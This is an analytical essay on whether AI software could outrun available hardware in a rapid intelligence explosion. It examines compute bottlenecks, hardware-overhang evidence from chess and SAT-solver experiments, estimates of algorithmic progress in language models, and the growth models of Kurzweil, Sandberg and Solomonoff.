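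The initial jump accounts for more of the headline result than one might expect. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently produced half of all AI progress, so three years of overall progress equals six years of software progress. A developer whose software progress became six times faster and then stayed at that pace would make those six years of progress in one year. About 60% of their assumed range for the initial speed-up lies above six. The table compares their results with a simple calculation in which the pace jumps once and then stays constant.

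| Progress achieved | Davidson and Houlden's model | One jump, then a constant pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years' worth within 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years' worth within 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years' worth within 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years' worth within 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The probabilities for one year are almost the same with or without the feedback loop, because acceleration in some simulations roughly offsets slowing in others. The loop makes a clear difference only over four months. Someone who doubts that the loop would occur could therefore still accept the 60% estimate if they accept the assumed jump.

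Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that they may overestimate the jump, because weaker AI systems would probably have found the easiest improvements before full automation arrived. But they leave out growth in computing power, which would add to progress.

### Would experiments run out of machines?

However many copies a project runs, they still have to wait for experiments, which use the same kind of machines. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson, puts this objection in the form of an equation that economists use for production:

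Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the computing power for experiments, L is the amount of research labour, and α sets the relative weight of the two inputs. Davidson gives them equal weight, so α is 0.5. The parameter ρ measures how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes. If ρ is negative, neither can fully make up for a lack of the other, and adding labour alone can't raise Y above a fixed ceiling.

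Suppose K, L and Y all equal 1 today, and copies of the first program multiply research labour by 1,000 while K stays the same. If ρ is −0.4, then L^ρ is 1,000^−0.4, or about 0.063. Averaging this with K^ρ, which is still 1, gives 0.53. Raising that to the power of 1/ρ, or −2.5, gives 4.9, so progress is about five times faster. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and Y approaches 0.5^−2.5, or about 5.7.

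| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

In a post that Davidson quotes, Epoch AI took the equivalent of −0.4 from a study of American manufacturing. It concluded that, with this value, a software-only explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

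Davidson doubts that estimates of ρ from factories apply to AI research. Economists base them on cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, but an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same machines can run more experiments. Researchers might also learn from smaller experiments, stop failed ones earlier, or work on improvements that need little computing power. Davidson finds it implausible that an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

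A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of those a developer can run. Davidson answers that software progress didn't slow down over the past decade, even though that number fell sharply because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI computing power. This is his best argument, although it relies on steady progress during a period when total computing power was growing quickly. He still gives only a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise the effective computing power used in training by a factor of 100,000 within a year.

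Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can substitute for computing power in AI research. They compared wages, computing costs, staff numbers and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they counted all research computing power, the two were good substitutes (equivalent to a ρ of about 0.6). When they counted only the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, the two were close to perfect complements, so extra labour would be almost useless without more computing power. The data don't show which result is correct. There were only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computing power was always a third of its training compute.

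The spare machines may ease the bottleneck. If they were doing unrelated work, a project can use some to run copies and others for experiments, which raises both L and K. But if an AI developer was already using them for experiments, each machine switched to running a copy leaves one fewer for testing the copies' ideas.

### Can a million researchers work at once?

Even with plenty of machines for experiments, a project might lack the tools to divide the work among all its researchers. In an Epoch AI essay, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many engineers join the team, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator might let them test many changes at once, but somebody has to build it first.

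AI research has similar delays. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so doubling the number of chips can double the number of simultaneous runs without halving the time each one takes. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. Copies of a program would have some advantages here, since they can share code and records without years of education. But they tend to share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

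He expects automation to bring a large, one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. The effect on progress depends on how quickly the tools for dividing and combining research improve. If they keep pace with the growing workforce, progress can accelerate as in the usual models. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology being developed, progress still accelerates but takes longer to do so. If they improve more slowly than both, progress may settle at a higher but steady rate.

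This weakens any argument that infers an intelligence explosion directly from an r above 1, because the estimates of r come from periods when the research workforce was far smaller. Nobody yet knows how serious the problem is. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined task, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring when extra agents stop helping. His argument applies mainly to the number of researchers, and progress can still speed up without a larger team if each copy becomes more intelligent.

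### How much spare hardware is enough?

An AI system may also need more computing power as it becomes more capable, so an overhang that looks large on the first day could run out. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this with "physical headroom", the computing power available when software first becomes good enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI, or broadly human-level AI), divided by the computing power that AGI requires. Headroom is close to the overhang ratio, although Burtsev doesn't define the requirement as the computing power needed for a single copy.

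The model also has a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. It compares how much each improvement in AI helps later research with how quickly further progress becomes harder. When the number is above 1, improvements build on each other. Extra computing power or effort can speed up research without changing this number, so rapid progress alone doesn't show that a feedback loop has taken hold. The time it takes to develop each new system also limits the speed of the loop. If each system takes six months and the reproduction number is 2, the effect of an improvement can at most double every six months, however much research effort the project adds.

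Burtsev illustrates headroom with a case in which the feedback is only slightly self-amplifying, and only for a time. Software reaches the AGI level after 12.9 years and superintelligence, far beyond human ability, after 24.7. Superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and the supply grows at a continuous rate of 25% a year. With headroom of 8, hardware delays neither. With headroom of 2, it delays only superintelligence. With headroom of 0.75, there isn't enough computing power even for AGI, so both are delayed.

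During the 11.8 years between the AGI and superintelligence levels, the supply of computing power grows about 19-fold. Headroom of 8 grows to more than 150, well above the 100 that superintelligence needs. Headroom of 2 grows to only 38, and the supply takes almost four more years to reach 100. With headroom of 0.75, AGI arrives about a year late and superintelligence nearly eight years late.

As Burtsev says, these numbers are illustrations, and nobody has measured most of the quantities behind them. Hardware may also grow faster than the fixed rate assumed here if AI speeds up the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple simulation in which AI fully automated software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth became explosive within six years, partly because higher output paid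 for more research.

Headroom of 8 is enough in Burtsev's example only because the software improves slowly enough for new machines to arrive. In his fastest scenario, software goes from AGI to superintelligence in less than six months. The supply of computing power would grow by only about 12% in that time, so the project would need headroom of almost 90 when it reached AGI.

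## Does the record show software lagging behind hardware?

The case for an overhang assumes that hardware and software improve separately. If they do, there should be fields where computers became much faster while programs stood still, then the programs caught up in a jump. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) uses records from six fields to examine how quickly and smoothly algorithms improve: logic problems, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, scheduling and optimisation, and machine learning.

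Better algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much to performance as better hardware did, mostly in small steps. Chess programs gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades. (A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points.) Go programs gained about one handicap stone a year for three decades. Hardware seemed to account for roughly half of the improvement in both games, though the chess estimates were very noisy.

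For an overhang, the smoothness of progress matters more than its average pace. A large overhang ratio requires a sudden fall in the computing power needed for a task, and Grace found little sign of such falls. Later chess records are consistent with this finding. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the rating of the best program from 1984 to 2018 and reports no jump worth more than ten years of ordinary progress. One jump in 2008 was worth four years.

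These records are a biased sample, as Grace warned. People write about algorithms that have improved a lot, and they track performance where it is easy to measure. In competitions for solving logic problems, programs improved by only 5–15% a year, well below the 41% a year of hardware that doubles every two years. Surveys that chose their problems after the fact found much faster progress. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats the 50–100% figure with low confidence and without updating it for anything since 2013. More data wouldn't remove a second bias, which is that every field in the sample already had working programs, while the overhang argument concerns a program that nobody can yet write.

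### Hanson's puzzle

Robin Hanson, one of Moravec's critics in 1998, thought it odd in 2013 that hardware and algorithms improved at rates within a factor of two of each other, because the industries that produce them are so different. Huge companies make hardware, relying on tight coordination and their own research laboratories. Algorithms come mostly from small groups that stick to their own problems but watch and copy each other.

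A twofold difference in growth rates can still produce a large gap over time. In the production-planning benchmark described earlier, hardware improved 1,000-fold in 15 years and algorithms improved 43,000-fold. The algorithms' growth rate was only about one and a half times the hardware's, but their total improvement was 43 times as large.

Hanson considered four explanations. Both technologies are digital, which makes formal reasoning about them easier, but many other digital technologies improve more slowly. Engineers in both fields use software tools, but they don't give the tools much of the credit. Better algorithms might make each new generation of chips possible, though Hanson had never heard the history told that way. He found it most plausible that hardware progress drives software progress, because researchers always have plenty of decent ideas that are hard to explore on slow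 computers, and faster computers let them try more.

He later added a variant in which people may already know a better algorithm, but it has too much fixed overhead to be worth running until machines are big enough.

If hardware progress drives software progress, overhangs should be small. Even a partial effect would shrink them greatly, because the overhang ratio grows exponentially with the delay. For instance, if faster machines help researchers enough to halve a 20-year delay, the ratio falls from 1,024 to 32. In Hanson's variant, the ratio could be close to 1, because people adopt each method at about the time their machines can run it.

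Similar growth rates don't prove that hardware leads. Money and talent flowed into all of computing over these decades and could have improved hardware and software separately. Hanson offered a test. Chips had stopped getting much faster at doing one step after another, but the number of steps they could do at once was still rising. If hardware leads, algorithms that can run in parallel should keep improving, while progress on those that can't should slow.

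### A chess champion on a 1994 desktop

The best-known evidence for unused computing power comes from chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using 30 linked processors and 480 custom chess chips. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) estimates how much of that hardware a better program would have needed.

Hippke used Stockfish 8, a free program first released in 2016 that relies on conventional search. To simulate older computers, Hippke limited how many positions the program could examine, played 10,000 games between these slowed-down versions and a series of older programs, and worked out a rating at each speed. Hippke then used old benchmarks to convert the speeds to MIPS and find the years when desktop computers reached them. The estimates of computing power are probably accurate to within 20%, and the dates to within two years.

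Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 with 68 MIPS. An Intel 486 chip running at 100 MHz, on sale in 1994, delivers about 70 MIPS. An ordinary desktop with the right program could therefore have matched the champion three years before IBM's supercomputer did. The gap between old and new software peaked at the equivalent of two to three orders of magnitude in computing power, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. The gap was narrower on the older 386 chips, because no program can do much with so little computing power.

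Hippke calls this gap a hardware overhang, meaning that enough computing power exists but the algorithms are poor. In the sense used by AI Impacts, chess had no overhang in 1997. The first program to beat Kasparov needed all of a machine that IBM had built for the purpose, so the overhang ratio was about 1 when the program arrived. Its designers had planned the hardware around the rating they wanted, expecting about 200 extra points for each tenfold increase in speed. Hippke's result is better evidence for a different part of the argument, that the first program to do something may be hundreds of times less efficient than a later one.

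The experiment also gives a reason to expect smaller gaps in AI. Leela Chess Zero, which is built around a neural network, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000 on a mid-1990s processor. A large enough network won't run on an old machine at all. Hippke concluded that if powerful AI depends on special chips or large memories, most of the world's existing computers can't contribute to an overhang.

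### How much of chess progress came from hardware?

In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered prizes of up to $10,000 for a fuller experiment. His description of it, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, separates three sources of progress: bigger computers, better software, and software better suited to bigger computers. Running a new program on an old machine mainly measures general improvement in software, while running an old program on a new machine also captures the gains from adapting to the hardware. An ordinary figure for "software progress" lies between these two measurements, depending on the machine used.

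Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) compares Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over those years, a good desktop processor became eight times faster, which is three doublings. The old program needed 32 times as much computing power to play as well as the new one, so software improved by the equivalent of five doublings. The faster processor alone closed between 30% and 50% of the rating gap, depending on the rating list. All the games were very short. Hippke expected longer games to give similar results but had not tested them.

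Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) credit hardware with much more in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They found that computing power explained 88% of the variation in Elo ratings among chess programs from 1957 to 2019, and that each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with another 242 points. Across chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, the share explained by computing power ranged from 49% to 94%.

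The 88% is a correlation, and programs that ran on faster machines were usually also newer. If search methods improved at the same time as processors, the share attributed to processors includes the gains from both. The slope still looks reasonable, at least for the earlier decades, because it is close to the 200 points per tenfold increase that the Deep Blue team had expected.

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different periods and levels of play. According to Hippke's comments in Christiano's thread, doubling the computing power adds about 300 Elo points on very slow machines, but only 30 after about ten doublings. Hardware therefore explains more of the early progress, and software more of the later progress. Hippke also compared Stockfish 13 with Rebel 6, a chess program from the 1990s, and concluded in the same post that no fixed percentage is a good answer, because the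 share due to algorithms grows with the number of years between the programs.

The answer also depends on the target chosen. On Hippke's curves, a modern program could have matched Fritz, the 1995 computer world champion, with about a fiftieth of the computing power, while modern hardware offered well over 1,000 times as much. By that target, hardware improved more than software. If the target is the level of 2015, software improved far more, because the old programs can barely reach that level on any machine.

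### New solvers on old machines

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) comes closer to Christiano's design because it tested both old and new programs on real old and new computers. The programs solve logic problems that ask whether some choice of true and false values can make a long formula true, a question that comes up in checking chip designs, among other things. Three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 tried 200 of these problems, with 15 minutes for each. The old computer had a 1999 Pentium III processor, and the new one dated from 2019.

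| Solver | Problems solved on the 1999 computer | Problems solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved an average of 94 problems, and the old solvers on the new computer solved an average of 80. Fichte and colleagues call this a slight advantage for software. The two groups tie at 124 if we count every problem that at least one solver in the group solved.

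Comparing the four combinations of old and new hardware and software is more informative than the contest itself. The old solvers averaged 53 problems on the old computer. New hardware alone added 27 problems and new software alone added 41, but the two together added 138. If their separate contributions had simply added up, the gain would have been about 68, so about half of the improvement appeared only when both were new. The exact share depends on the choice of problems, because a solver that runs out of time gets no credit for coming close.

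Three solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style, without tricks for particular hardware, show the same interaction. His version of the older search method solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one. His version of the method that replaced it, which learns from dead ends, solved 31 on the old computer and 98 on the new one, so its lead grew from 25 problems to 94.

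MapleSat19 had won the 2019 competition for such solvers, but on the old computer it did worse than the other two new solvers and worse than siege did on the new computer. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation but suspected that MapleSat19's developers had tuned it closely to modern machines.

### Could anyone have written the program at the time?

In both the chess and the logic experiments, an old computer runs a program that nobody had when the computer was new. The newer programs do perform better than the old ones, but people at the time could have benefited only if they could have found the better programs with the machines they had.

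It is doubtful that programmers could have developed Stockfish on 1995 hardware. Its developers test new versions by playing them against old ones, and they need many games to detect a small improvement. A desktop processor from 2021 examines around 78 million positions a second and, at a minute per game, plays 1,000 games in about 17 hours. A 1995 Pentium examined about 6,000 positions a second, so it would have needed more than 20 years to play the same games at the same depth. Programmers in 1995 could have tested shallower games, but a change that helps a program that looks 8 moves ahead may not help one that looks 20 ahead.

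Go is a more extreme example. A participant in Christiano's thread pointed out that KataGo, a free Go program, plays at a strong amateur level on one ordinary processor core when it considers a single line of play per move. Older programs can't reach that level even on large computing clusters. KataGo's skill comes from a neural network trained on an enormous number of games against itself, and that training needs modern chips. Someone who looked only at the computing power needed to run KataGo would wrongly conclude that computers had been powerful enough for decades. The participant thought the search methods around the network were comparatively old, and that better hardware had made the networks practical.

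Finding a program can take far more computing power than running it. When it does, software follows hardware quite closely, and there are spare machines as soon as the program exists. devrandom described this surplus left over from training.

The logic solvers are a partial exception. Their central idea, learning from dead ends, didn't need later hardware, even if many of the refinements did. Grasp already used the idea in 1996, and it solved 73 problems on the 1999 computer, nearly as many as the 2019 champion did there.

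Another participant objected to generalizing from chess. Chess has a long, consistent record because its programmers spent decades accumulating small tricks, and a field transformed by one insight would have left no such record. This participant wrote that for some problems, a single paper cut the computing requirement by 20 orders of magnitude. The objection is also fair to raise about Grace's sample, but it doesn't settle whether progress on general intelligence would come from many small improvements or from one insight.

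### AI methods that work only at scale

If most advances in AI are compute-dependent, meaning their advantage appears or grows only at large scale, then software can't get far ahead of hardware, and researchers who test ideas on small machines may discard the best ones.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago tested several well-known changes on small versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They trained each version at two sizes for 50,000 steps. In the table, a gain of 2 means that the changed model matched the unmodified one with half the training compute, and a gain below 1 means that it needed more.

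| Change | Expected type | Gain, 50 million settings | Gain, 110 million settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent of compute | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent of compute | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent of compute | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent of compute | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent on compute | 0.67 | 0.93 |
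| Sparse attention | Dependent on compute | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range, and rotary encoding gives the model each word's position in the text. The other three changes affect "attention", the step in which the model relates each word to the rest. FlashAttention reorganises that calculation to suit the chip's memory, which saves time (a third in the larger model) without reducing the arithmetic. Multi-query and sparse attention simplify the calculation itself.

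The team expected this pattern, but the test is weak. The two model sizes differ by only a factor of about two. The supposedly dependent methods went from harmful to roughly neutral, so the experiment never reached a scale where they helped. The combined gain from the supposedly independent methods fell by almost half, which casts some doubt on that label. The reported gain of 0.96 for sparse attention in the larger model is also puzzling, because sparse attention ended with a clearly lower error than the unmodified version, which should mean a gain above 1 by the study's own definition.

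The claim that the biggest advances are compute-dependent rests mainly on the published literature. Using the transformer's original results on translation, Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of 20 to 50 times for this 2017 design, which is behind today's language models. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest article about the same project for Epoch AI's newsletter, suggests that compute-dependent methods may account for 99% of the cumulative gain. But nearly all the examples the team found were the transformer and its relatives, so this is nearly a claim about one invention.

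Davidson's reply to arguments of this kind is that software progress hasn't slowed even though AI companies can run fewer experiments near the size of their largest models. Josephson answers that a test on a few hundred of the latest chips, though small for a leading company today, would have been vast several years ago and may be big enough to show which methods will work at full scale.

### What the transformer was worth

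The most direct evidence comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they looked for the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and found that most had improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch to the transformer itself, improved it about eightfold. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

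They then trained transformers of various sizes alongside LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power to reach one level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the training runs of 2023 and estimated that switching to an early transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 352. They attributed another factor of 3.7 to better rules for balancing a model's size against its training data, and about 2.6 to everything else they included. Multiplied together, these factors give a gain of roughly 3,360. The first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of it in logarithmic terms.

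On this account, much of the apparently steady software progress that people measured came from a couple of ideas whose benefits grew as companies bought more computers. This account also fits Hanson's test rather well. An LSTM reads text one word at a time, while a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel.

The extrapolation is the weak point. The largest LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 calculations, while the training runs of 2023 used about 10^22, so a slightly different slope in the small experiments would change the factor of 352 considerably. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTMs, which researchers have studied far less at large scale. The experiments also leave out everything developers now do after the initial training, including teaching models to reason at length.

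### How fast is AI software improving?

Until recently, forecasters relied heavily on *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They estimated from 231 models released between 2012 and 2023 that the training compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen nearly threefold a year. They acknowledged that their method couldn't separate better algorithms from better data.

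Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, found a more serious problem. The calculation treats all developers in a given year as having equally good algorithms, but some are ahead, and the quality of their algorithms may affect how much data and computing power they use. A company with excellent methods might stop at a modest dataset because its model is already the best on the market. The calculation would then understate how useful extra data is and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time.

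The size of the error could be large. The estimated rate of progress is a fraction:

Rate of software progress = (yearly improvement with the dataset held fixed) / (improvement from a larger dataset)

Ho and colleagues used a denominator of around 0.04. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed and vary only the data give about 0.37. Using the larger number in the denominator makes the rate about nine times lower. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 13% a year, and software would be far behind hardware. Whitfill presents this as a first pass, since the two studies could differ for many other reasons. The method can also underestimate progress. In a simulation with true progress of 45% a year, it gave 93% when developers with better algorithms used less data, and 16.5% when they used more.

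The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues gives about 2.1 times a year. It builds on experiments, which avoids most of this bias, so a ninefold correction is probably too large. Other recent estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks directly for newer models that match older ones with less training compute, and its estimates range from 2 to 400 times a year. In a 2026 review of the evidence in Epoch AI's newsletter, the author's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

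A tenfold yearly gain is hard to explain by new algorithms alone. At that rate, the gain over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, should be about a millionfold, yet their designs aren't very different. The review's author thinks much of the improvement came from better training data. Developers filter their text more carefully, pay specialists to write examples, and use existing models to produce material for new ones. In one early case, a model trained to imitate a larger one kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute.

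Part of the apparent software progress from better data is a delayed return on earlier spending on hardware. According to the review, models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. But when a small model learns from a large one, somebody has to train the large one first, and most estimates leave out the compute that takes.

All these figures concern training, but an overhang depends on the compute used to run models. The most relevant estimate comes from the falling price of running open models that reach a fixed score on a test of scientific knowledge. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, Tadepalli cites a 3.2-fold yearly improvement, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 6.8. For comparison, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts growth in computing power per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year and in hardware spending at about 2.5-fold, which multiply to 3.75-fold.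 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts yearly growth in training compute for the largest models at fivefold and yearly improvement in training efficiency at two- to sixfold.

Hanson's coincidence therefore still holds if hardware progress means growth in the total computing power that developers can use. If it means growth in computing power per dollar, software is now improving almost three times as fast. Neither comparison shows software lagging. However, both cover only what AI can already do, because the price of running a model can't be used to measure progress towards an ability that no model has.

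### How separate are the two curves?

Where programs already work, perhaps a third of software progress would have happened without newer hardware. In the logic experiments, replacing the old solvers with new ones added 41 problems on the 1999 computer and 111 on the 2019 computer, so the older computer got 37% of the benefit. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that ten years of better algorithms may have made a very small training run only about 20 times more efficient, compared with 3,360 times for a large one. On a logarithmic scale, the smaller gain is also 37% of the larger. The two percentages measure different things and agree by chance, but both indicate that software progress depends partly, but not entirely, on hardware.

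A missing idea could still leave a good deal of computing power unused, and the transformer gives some sense of how much. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its advantage over the LSTM was up to about 77-fold on the training runs of 2017, and that an early transformer's advantage was about 350-fold on those of 2023. If nobody had thought of the transformer until 2023, an LSTM using all the available computing power could already have reached any ability that a transformer could reach with less than a 350th of it. The overhang in training compute for a new ability could therefore have been at most about 350-fold. The training compute of notable models grew nearly 5,000-fold over those six years, but the delay would have made the jump only five or ten times larger.

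Even that may be too high, because better software also leads companies to buy more hardware. Companies bought the computers of 2023 largely because transformers kept improving as they were made larger. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that companies typically spend more on training when it becomes more efficient, because a more intelligent system is worth so much. Without transformers, many of the machines that would have made up the overhang might not have existed.

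The limit of 350 applies only if the older method keeps improving with more computing power, as LSTMs did in these experiments. There is no such limit for an ability that no known method would reach on any affordable machine. Hardware could then exceed what the ability requires and keep growing for decades without producing it, and no one could tell from a record of existing programs. Whether AI in 2026 is missing an idea needed for such an ability is a separate question from how fast its present methods improve.

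## How does the argument compare with accelerating returns?

The usual argument for a hardware overhang depends on AI software stalling and then jumping. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil uses the same S-curves to forecast much smoother progress. He accepts that every technology eventually reaches its limits, but expects a new one to take over each time, early enough that overall progress never pauses.

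### A cascade of S-curves

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In both, each stage produces more capable methods, which help create the next stage. Each method, such as fitting smaller transistors onto a chip, improves exponentially until it exhausts its potential and another method replaces it. Replying to a critic in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he describes the result as a cascade of S-curves, in which each curve levels off and innovation produces the next.

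His main evidence is a plot of the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, based on 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. These machines used five successive technologies: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Growth continued through every change of technology, so he expected it to continue after Moore's law ended. He dated that end to 2019 at the latest, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide.

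Overall performance grows smoothly only if each method's successor arrives on time. Suppose every method doubles in performance every two years and can improve 100-fold, which takes about 13 years. Overall performance keeps doubling every two years if a successor is always ready, but it stops improving for ten years if one successor is ten years late. Four changes of technology without a long pause are fair evidence about computing hardware, but much weaker evidence about AI software, which McCarthy thought was held back by a lack of ideas.

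Kurzweil also claims that the growth rate itself rises. On his chart, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. If the two earlier rates are dated to the middle of their periods, the doubling time halved roughly every 45 years. Had that trend continued, the doubling time would be about eight months in 2026. *From AGI to ASI* gives a recent growth rate that implies a doubling time of more than 20 months. The two figures cover different kinds of machine, but the gap is large enough to suggest that growth in computing speed per dollar has slowed since 2001.

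Higher spending has more than made up the difference, and the total computing power available to developers now doubles roughly every six months. This fits another part of Kurzweil's law, that people devote more resources to a technology as it becomes more effective. Relying on higher spending also makes the smooth curve less likely to last, because spending on chips can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year in an economy that grows by a few per cent.

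Kurzweil thought the overall rate of technological progress was doubling every decade, and he predicted that the twenty-first century would produce about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 pace. That total counts each decade at the pace reached by its end. A continuous rise gives nearer 15,000 years, which makes little difference to the argument. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, records his predictions that AI will do everything a person can by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with it. He calls the second event the Singularity, but writes that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that growth just becomes too fast for people to follow.

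### Why does Kurzweil's curve stay smooth?

Sandberg reduces the law to a few equations in his review of singularity models. V is the pace of technology, W is the world's total knowledge, and c₁ and c₂ are constants:

V = c₁W

W′ = c₂V

More knowledge speeds up technology, and faster technology produces more knowledge, so W grows exponentially at the rate c₁c₂. Kurzweil then adds a supply of computing resources, N, which also grows exponentially, and makes the growth of knowledge proportional to both:

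W′ = kNW, where N = e^(gt)

Here k sets the initial growth rate of knowledge and g is the growth rate of the resources. The solution is a double exponential, meaning an exponential of an exponential:

W = W₀ exp[(k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

If N doubles every ten years and knowledge at first doubles every eight, the doubling time for knowledge halves each decade, to four years, then two, then one. It keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so W is finite on every date.

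Sandberg objects that Kurzweil's model gives computing resources, N, a fixed growth rate that doesn't depend on knowledge, W, though more knowledge would presumably make the economy richer and the chips better. If N is instead proportional to W, the equation becomes W′ = kW², and each doubling of W takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes ten years, the next takes five and the one after that two and a half, so W becomes infinite after 20 years. Kurzweil's curve doesn't reach infinity in a finite time because his model leaves out this feedback.

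In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil argued that the value of a database to one user rises only with the logarithm of its size. That leads to an equation such as W′ = (1 + log W)W, which also gives double exponential growth. But squaring the logarithm makes W infinite at a finite date. Starting from W = 1, the original equation reaches about 5.6 after one unit of time and the squared version about 4.7. After one and a half units, they reach about 33 and 1.3 million. Nobody can measure knowledge precisely enough to choose between such equations in advance.

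### Growth from feedback alone

Solomonoff included the feedback in his model 16 years before Kurzweil's essay. The model starts once machines can solve scientific problems about as well as people. C is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and AI, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is yearly spending on AI, scaled so that a year's spending at R = 1 would buy, at the starting price, as much research capacity as the whole human community has.

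C′ = Rx

(log x)′ = AC

Spending adds AI researchers to the community, and the community makes computing cheaper. Solomonoff assumed that people alone would double computing power per dollar every four years, so A = ln 2/4, or about 0.173. Combining the two equations gives:

C′ = A(C² − 1)/2 + R

The squared term represents the feedback. Once AI has doubled the community, computing power per dollar doubles every two years instead of four, so the same budget adds researchers faster. C then becomes infinite at a finite date. For the three budgets below, Solomonoff published times of 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years until that date, and Sandberg repeated them. Integrating the equation directly gives 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years, which the table uses.

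| Yearly spending (R) | Years until the community doubles | Years until it is 10 times as large | Years until it is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| 0.01 | 15.1 | 20.2 | 21.4 |

The budget mostly affects how long the early stage lasts. In every case, the community takes between 1.1 and 1.2 years to grow from ten times its original size to infinity, because by then the squared term is far larger than R. With R at 0.1, the community takes more than five years to double, but later grows from ten to a hundred times its original size in about one year.

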